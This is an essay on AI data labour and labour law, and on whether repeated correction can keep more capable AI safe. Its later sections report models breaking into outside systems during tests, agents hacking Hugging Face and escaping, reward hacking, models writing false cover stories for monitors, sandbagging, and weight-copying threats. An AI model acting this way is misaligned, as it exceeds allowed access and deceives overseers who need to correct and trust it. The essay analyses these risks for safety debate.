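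Historians Andrew Russell and Lee Vinsel argued in *Hail the Maintainers* (2016) that societies celebrate innovation even though most work with technology goes into keeping existing things running. They drew on Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who found in her history of housework that washing machines and vacuum cleaners did not free women from chores, partly because standards of cleanliness rose. Similarly, as a chatbot improves, its users may start to complain about mistakes they once tolerated. The essay relies on historical examples, which are better evidence of what societies celebrate than of how much they should spend on maintenance.

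In *Rethinking Repair* (2014), Steven J. Jackson, a scholar of information and technology, asked what people would notice if they treated breakdown and decay as the normal condition of technology. He used examples such as the workers who dismantle old ships in Bangladesh, and argued that repair often requires invention. OpenAI's engineers, for instance, had to develop new ways of searching training data to trace the goblins. Jackson's chapter helps explain why people overlook repair, but he did not measure pay or status, so it can't show that anyone underpays for repair.

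Contracts hide many of the workers. Mary Gray, an anthropologist, and Siddharth Suri, a computer scientist, called such labour "ghost work" in their 2019 book of that name. They spent five years interviewing and surveying people in the US and India who worked through four online platforms. Customers often thought that software had done a task when a person had done it or corrected the result. Platforms also left workers to find tasks, learn the rules and dispute rejected work in their own time. Secrecy agreements and chains of subcontractors similarly hide workers in AI companies' supply chains. An annotator may not know which model an example will train, and users cannot find out who labelled it.

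### Is the work undervalued?

"Undervalued" can mean that workers earn too little, that others don't respect the work, or that companies do too little of it. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true without the others. For example, a doctor who grades medical answers for $150 an hour may be well paid even if the developer hires too few doctors.

Companies that hire in poorer countries can argue that their low pay reflects local alternatives. When Sama's staff took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. A randomised trial by Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021) found that young people in Nairobi who received Sama's training and a chance at a job at the company later earned more than a control group. This is strong evidence that the jobs helped many people who got them.

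But comparing pay with local alternatives leaves out the risk of psychological harm. Suppose a labelling job pays 50 cents an hour more than the next best job, or $1,000 over a year of 2,000 hours. If one labeller in five develops PTSD, and it costs each of them $10,000 in treatment and lost income, the expected cost per labeller is $2,000. On average, people who took the job would be worse off, even though it paid more and they chose it freely.

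Employers may also be able to pay less than the work is worth to them. An employer that has to raise everyone's wage to attract more labour makes the most profit by paying

w = v × ε / (1 + ε),

where v is the value of an extra hour's work to the employer, and ε is the percentage by which the supply of labour rises when pay rises by 1%. If people can easily switch employers and ε is 10, they receive 91% of that value. Dube, Jacobs, Naidu and Suri (2020), in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, estimated that ε was only about 0.1 on Mechanical Turk. An employer that used all the power this implies would pay about 9% of the value. Many customers pay more than that out of fairness or habit, and the estimate doesn't cover Sama or the newer platforms. It does show that a website with thousands of competing customers can still leave workers with little bargaining power.

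Experts with scarce skills earn more per hour through these platforms than many people with permanent jobs. Karya paid annotators nearly 20 times the Indian minimum wage, though it is a non-profit and limits how much each person can earn. The evidence therefore supports the claim that pay is low for many general annotators, especially those who spend hours unpaid or handle disturbing material, but not for the field as a whole.

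The evidence that data work has low status is broader but weaker. Sambasivan and colleagues found this attitude in several countries, and Google and Meta have both described people who worked on their products as other companies' employees. One sign of change is that NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks in 2021, which gives researchers more reason to do such work carefully. The track does little for annotators, whom papers seldom name.

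A company that bears only part of the harm from its model's failures has reason to spend too little on preventing them. Suppose an extra $1 million of testing would prevent 1,000 failures, and each failure costs users $5,000 and the company $500 in refunds and lost business. The testing would save users $5 million but the company only $500,000, so a company that considered only its profits would not pay for it.

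OpenAI's GPT-4o launch is a plausible real example of underinvestment, since the company had no test for sycophancy even though a method for testing it had existed for years. But a missing test is easy to identify in hindsight. To show that a company underinvests in general, researchers would need to know how many failures extra work prevents and how much each failure costs, and developers publish little about either. The claim that companies underinvest has a good theoretical basis but few measurements to support it.

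Higher pay would not automatically solve this problem, because a developer with a fixed correction budget might have to hire half as many annotators if it paid each one twice as much. Better pay could still improve the work by keeping experienced annotators in the job and, if the company structures the pay well, by making careful checking worth the effort.

AI is taking over some general rating and labelling, which could reduce demand for workers and weaken their position further. Gray and Suri expected automation to keep creating new tasks for people just beyond what machines can do. Specialist work has grown, which partly supports their prediction, but the new jobs often go to different people. For example, an annotator whom xAI dismissed in 2025 could not simply become one of the doctors or engineers it wanted to hire.

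### The EU Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted new rules for platform work in 2024 and gave its 27 member states until 2 December 2026 to write them into national law. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, set out the main changes:

- If a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.
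- Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and only a human can decide to suspend or dismiss them.
- Platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing these systems, and must give workers a private way to communicate with each other.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline to write the directive into national law, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026). Shortly before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so annotators in most of the EU cannot yet rely on the new presumption against a platform. On deadline day the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping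 new directive* (2026)). It can also take late governments to court, and the court can fine them.

The EU rules apply to platform work performed in the Union, online or on site, wherever the platform is based. A translator in Milan who rates chatbot answers for an American platform could therefore benefit, but a labeller in Nairobi who does the same task for a French developer could not. The presumption of employment would also not help staff who already have employment contracts with an outsourcing firm.

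### The ILO's platform convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, adopted Convention No. 193 on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work. The convention covers pay, safety, employment status and the use of algorithms to manage workers, according to The Online Citizen's *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026).

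ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) is not yet in force. It binds only countries that ratify it, and takes effect a year after the second ratification. Because the vote was in June 2026, it cannot apply before June 2027. In September, unions in Mauritius were still pressing their government to ratify it, according to BWI's *Mauritius*.

The Convention covers online work and self-employed people. ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* explains that countries must look at the facts of a working relationship, not just the wording of a contract. Several rules address problems that annotators have reported. Platforms would have to pay what they owe on time and in full. Workers could ask for a written explanation when an automated decision cuts off their access to work, and for a review when their account is suspended or their payment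 withheld. Countries would have to protect workers' health and let them leave a situation that they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger, though a court might have to decide whether hours of violent video count as such a danger.

The Convention's pay rules are weaker. Only platform workers who are employees would have a right to the minimum wage, though governments would have to consider extending it to others. There is no rule on unpaid waiting time. BHRRC warns that the Convention's flexibility could let governments exclude people by how they classify them.

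RIPESS (2026), a network that campaigns for a cooperative economy, reads the treaty as covering data labelling and content moderation. That seems right for platforms such as Remotasks, which assign work through automated systems. But a "digital labour platform" has to use automated decision-making to organise or arrange the work, so an outsourcing firm with offices, managers and ordinary employment contracts may not count as one. The treaty would also require governments to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries, but a developer that only buys the labelling looks more like a customer than either. Even if Kenya ratified it, the treaty would therefore not clearly make a company like Meta responsible for workers at a firm like Sama.

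### Collective agreements

A collective agreement could cover what these laws leave out, such as pay for waiting time, limits on disturbing material, counselling, and notice when a client cancels a project. Unions have won agreements with some delivery and cleaning platforms in Europe, starting with the Danish cleaning platform Hilfr in 2018, but these don't apply to annotators.

Competition law can treat an agreement on prices among self-employed annotators as a cartel. The European Commission issued guidelines in 2022 that allow many self-employed people who work alone to bargain collectively, but the main US protections for collective bargaining cover employees, not independent contractors.

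Even a recognised union has limited power if the client can move the work. An agreement with Sama would have bound Sama, but Meta could still have ended the contract and sent the work elsewhere. Workers would have more protection if the developer itself signed the agreement, or if its contracts required every supplier to meet the same terms.

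## Can repeated correction keep up with more capable systems?

Developers can rely on repeated correction to keep increasingly capable models safe if five things are true:

- Failures show up before they do irreversible harm.
- Engineers can trace those failures to their causes.
- A fix also works in situations that nobody tested.
- The capacity to correct grows as fast as the need for correction.
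- Developers stop when correction falls behind.

These premises can partly substitute for each other. For example, if developers reliably stop in time, it matters less that their capacity has fallen behind. How firmly each premise must hold depends on the kind of failure.

### When late correction is tolerable

For an ordinary product fault, the total harm is roughly

harm = failures per day × harm per failure × days until the fix.

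A fault that causes 1,000 failures a day, each costing a user $10, costs users $300,000 if the fix takes 30 days and $150,000 if it takes 15. Some users can suffer permanent harm, for example by acting on bad medical advice, but the fault doesn't stop engineers from correcting the system.

An irreversible failure of the whole system is different, because people don't get another attempt. If such a failure has a chance q of happening each year, the chance of getting through n years without one is

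(1 − q)ⁿ.

Over ten years, this is about 90% if q is 1% and 60% if q is 5%. Learning to fix the fault faster after it occurs doesn't change either figure.

| Kind of failure | Example | Effect of late correction |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and limited | ChatGPT mentions goblins too often | The failures continue for a while and then stop |
| Concealed | An agent leaves a security hole in a program and reports the work as finished | Harm can build up for years before anyone looks |
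| Irreversible | A model copies its weights to computers that its developer doesn't control | No later fix reaches the copy |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of catastrophic risks from its models, also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. It makes a separate claim about "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly poor work across many tasks. This sabotage could stay hidden for a long time because no single task would look alarming.

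### The case for learning from use

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), the company explained that it used to expect a sudden jump to human-level AI, which developers could prepare for only by being very cautious with weak systems. OpenAI took this approach in 2019, when it delayed releasing the full version of GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of gradually stronger systems, so it tries to make the next one safe by learning from the current one. Gradual releases also give society time to adapt. As exceptions, OpenAI said it might limit a dangerous model to trusted users, or release only the tools and technologies that the model had developed.

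Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, gave a reason to think that correction can keep up. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argued that judging work is usually easier than producing it, so people could supervise an AI that does alignment research even if it works better and faster than they do. They would only have to align a model about as good as a human researcher, which could then help them align the next one. In January 2026, Leike wrote that alignment was not solved but increasingly looked solvable.

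Some recent results support this optimism. GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's tests, and Claude agents wrote corrections for ten faults that also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Developers are also getting better at predicting faults before release. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that simulates a model's deployment using about 1.3 million conversations. The method's estimates of how often a behaviour would occur were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, according to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum.

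Driverless cars are an example of staged deployment that has mostly worked. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, points out that Waymo started with safety drivers in suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was good. Reliable driving there allowed it to move to harder roads, which supplied the data for the next improvement. By contrast, Skorburg notes, companies release language-model agents with far more abilities than anyone has shown to be reliable, and they seldom limit them to similarly easy conditions. Skorburg argues that this unreliability makes an AI takeover less likely for now, since agents that often fail at long tasks would probably fail at a takeover. This protection disappears as engineers make agents more reliable.

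### Wentworth's argument

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth made the best-known case against depending on trial and error. He grants that it works well in most technical fields and that people will probably survive if it works for AI. He concludes that trial and error fails in most of the futures where AI kills everyone, so researchers who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on those futures.

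This is an argument about where effort is most useful, and it doesn't require trial and error to be likely to fail. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it works, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it does and a 60% risk if it doesn't. The total risk is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.04 + 0.12 = 16%.

Three-quarters of the risk comes from the futures in which trial and error fails, although they are four times less likely.

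Wentworth mentions two well-known ways repeated correction could fail. A model's ability could jump suddenly, leaving developers only one attempt, or a model could behave well to deceive them. But the essay is mostly about simpler failures, which can happen without a deceptive or even very capable model.

Repeated correction can fail when it removes the signs of a problem without fixing the problem. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers learn to write software that fails silently, so customers have as many problems as before, but the executive hears about fewer of them. Wentworth thinks that training on human ratings (RLHF) fixes some problems but likewise makes the rest harder to see.

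People may also fail to ask the right question. For example, someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, and the design might work and be widely built before anyone asks whether it could be turned into a bomb. Testing how well the generator produces power would not reveal this danger. Some harms also appear too slowly for a test to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but the damage it did to people's brains became clear only after decades of widespread use.

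Asking another AI what to look for helps only if people can judge its answer. In another of Wentworth's examples, a medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder. If one adviser warns that the powder will explode and another calls the process a magic ritual, the lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right. This example challenges Leike's view that checking is easier than producing. Although a proof is easy to check, checking a prediction about an unfamiliar technology may require most of the knowledge needed to make it.

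Wentworth quotes Paul Christiano, a pioneer of RLHF, on goals that are hard to measure. Trial and error can find the best way to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is easy to observe, but it can't find the best way to help him decide whether he *should*, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good.

### Replies to Wentworth

Critics reply that trial and error works better in some fields than in others, depending on how quickly feedback comes and how good it is. They add that researchers can often turn a difficult problem into one that allows more attempts. For example, nobody can directly test a method for making a superhuman model report everything it knows, but researchers can propose methods for simplified cases and look for counterexamples.

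With the earlier numbers, raising the chance that trial and error works from 80% to 85% would cut the total risk from 16% to 13.25%. Lowering the risk in futures where trial and error fails from 60% to 50% would cut the total to 14%. So improving trial and error can be worth as much as preparing for its failure, depending on how hard each is.

Another objection is that organisations have always rewarded people for hiding problems, and humanity has survived. Wentworth answers that humanity survived only because twentieth-century technology made it hard to wipe out the species. That is a fair answer about extinction, but many organisations have also learned to find hidden problems through auditors, accident investigators and protection for whistleblowers.

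The claim about RLHF has partly held up. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making the model more correct. But developers no longer rely on human approval alone, and red-team exercises and audits are meant to expose problems. Wentworth's essay also predates most of the evidence of deceptive behaviour in language models. Researchers were able to study that behaviour because it appeared in models too weak to cause a catastrophe. This early chance to study it is the best argument for optimism about trial and error, provided the lessons carry over to models that are better at concealing their behaviour.

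### Failures that nobody noticed for months

Two discoveries at Anthropic in 2026 show that a failure can be recorded without anyone noticing it. In July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. The search missed some transcripts, and in August staff collecting material for METR found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)).

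Anthropic also took eleven months to notice a gap in one of its safety classifiers, and finding it led the company to revise an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog review of the company's document.

The January case shows that a clean record can be misleading, because serious incidents can go unnoticed. METR's March review (2026) of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 relied partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. When METR wrote it, nobody knew that an early version of the model had already broken into a real system during a test in January. Because the break-in happened during a test, it doesn't contradict the record of public use.

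Simulating deployment can also miss rare failures. OpenAI's method can't estimate rates below about one in 200,000 messages. In a product that handles a billion messages a day, a fault just under that limit would cause about 5,000 failures a day. That is acceptable for a harmless quirk like unwanted mentions of goblins, which some user would soon complain about. For a failure that could do irreversible harm, one undetected case might be too many.

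### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low in the previous report. Its argument draws on its experience with earlier models, adversarially designed training and its alignment tests. The report says this argument could be wrong because relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

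Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

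The reason matters more than the rating, because limited ability is a safeguard that developers are working to remove. Treat the risk as

risk = P(able to cause a catastrophe) × P(does so, if able).

If the first probability is 1% and the second is 10%, the risk is one in 1,000. If a later model is 90% likely to be able and nothing else improves, the risk rises 90-fold to 9%. To keep it at one in 1,000, the developer would have to lower the second probability from 10% to about 0.1%, and have tests good enough to show it. These numbers are invented, but the same problem applies to any safety argument that depends on what a model can't do.

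METR's review was brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review is good evidence that the published argument was weak, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the models were.

METR's later work suggests that the safety margin is shrinking. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

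### Known faults that survived correction

Identifying a fault in a model doesn't guarantee a lasting fix. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's break-ins to poor operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in the safety documents of earlier models, but they were still present when a badly configured test gave the models internet access.

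The configuration error was an ordinary fault, and routine correction should prevent most repeats. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic has removed the other two. Later models attacked outside targets far less often in UK AISI's simulations, but they also recognised more of the tests as tests. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, sees the same problem across the industry. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to know whether training has made models better behaved or has only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks.

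People's view of Anthropic often depends on how deep they think such faults go. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that if safety mainly requires excellent operations and people who care, the company could achieve it by fixing some poor practices. If the problems go well beyond that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone". Repeated corrections that keep working in new situations, including ones the models don't recognise as tests, would support the hopeful view. The return of motivated reasoning counts against it, though one fault in one family of models can't settle the question.

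### Can the capacity to correct grow fast enough?

A developer can correct more faults in each model generation and still fall behind. Suppose one generation has 100 serious faults and the developer can correct 120. With each new generation, the number of faults grows by 50% and the developer's capacity grows by 30%. After one generation, there are 150 faults and capacity for 156. After two, there are 225 faults and capacity for about 203, which leaves a backlog of about 22 faults that will keep growing at these rates.

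Nobody has measured these two growth rates for a real developer. More capable models raise both, because they fail in new ways and do more of the correcting. Which rate is faster probably depends on how much of the correction work a program can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on automatically checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI will speed up routine correction most and help least with concealed failures, where no program can tell whether a model's good behaviour is genuine.

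Measurement may be falling behind too. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found a widening gap between what models can do and what anyone can verify as safe.

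Leike proposes handing alignment research to AI. If the AI's solutions only looked right, this would not help correction keep up with more capable systems, because people would have more proposed corrections and no better way to choose between them.

### Will developers stop in time?

Developers have sometimes stopped or slowed development. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety regressions. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing their reinforcement learning after the summer's incidents. Anthropic also delayed the pre-training of a recent model to improve its security.

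But cancelling a release doesn't make a model harmless. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running on unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) date the first escapes inside OpenAI to May and write that the company disclosed the problem only at the end of July, and incompletely. They campaign against building superhuman AI and are harsh critics of OpenAI. If their dates are right, though, the first escapes came about two months before the attack, and OpenAI's response to that warning failed.

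Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that correction is keeping up. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff have found these models hard or even impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

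The sources gave two main reasons why repeated correction may not keep up with more capable systems. Reinforcement learning makes models better at getting rewards by cheating, including by getting around safeguards. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, and some have written a false "cover story" for the monitors. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

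OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

The sources are anonymous, and their number doesn't show what share of the staff agrees with them. Outsiders also can't examine the models. Still, these people have seen evidence that the public hasn't, and neither company denied in its response that its strongest models were difficult to control.

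Some employees suggest keeping the strongest models inside the companies and selling only products built with them, much as OpenAI had foreseen in 2025. This would keep the models away from criminals, but iterative deployment depends on wide use, and a few thousand employees would find rare faults much more slowly than hundreds of millions of users. The models would also have access to the company's code and the training of its next model, where an irreversible failure could do the most damage.

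Outside evaluators could make a promise to stop more credible. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's in October, and it wants evaluators who hold no shares in it. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

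Cotra thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. An auditor needs a clear claim to check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Anthropic also sets its own thresholds, and it changed two of them between its risk reports. A promise to stop "if the risk becomes too high" means little until someone outside the company can say how high is too high.

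### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor and colleagues would not make safety depend so heavily on correcting the model. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's abilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected the idea that AI is a separate, superintelligent species.

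Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to reform, a position they place between two others. The first is that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, a view they attribute to many AI executives and also to critics who focus on slowing AI down. The second is that existing institutions should be protected from change. In medicine, for example, some people expect AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make trials faster while keeping them safe.

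They favour many defences, of which alignment is only one, and call resilience the most neglected. Resilience is society's ability to absorb a failure and recover from it. A hospital that keeps backups and can work on paper for a week will survive a cyberattack whether the attacker was a person, a criminal's chatbot or a misaligned agent, even if no developer foresaw the attack. Such defences also work against models with public weights, which no developer can recall.

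Resilience is most useful against failures that are too serious to treat as product faults but that society can still recover from. It can also make some otherwise irreversible failures reversible, as a backup does for deleted records. It helps less against a slow, concealed failure, because people don't start to recover from harm they haven't noticed. The remedy Kapoor and colleagues propose would also be held back by the slowness they expect of institutions, since hospitals, banks and governments would have to build these defences while the models keep improving.
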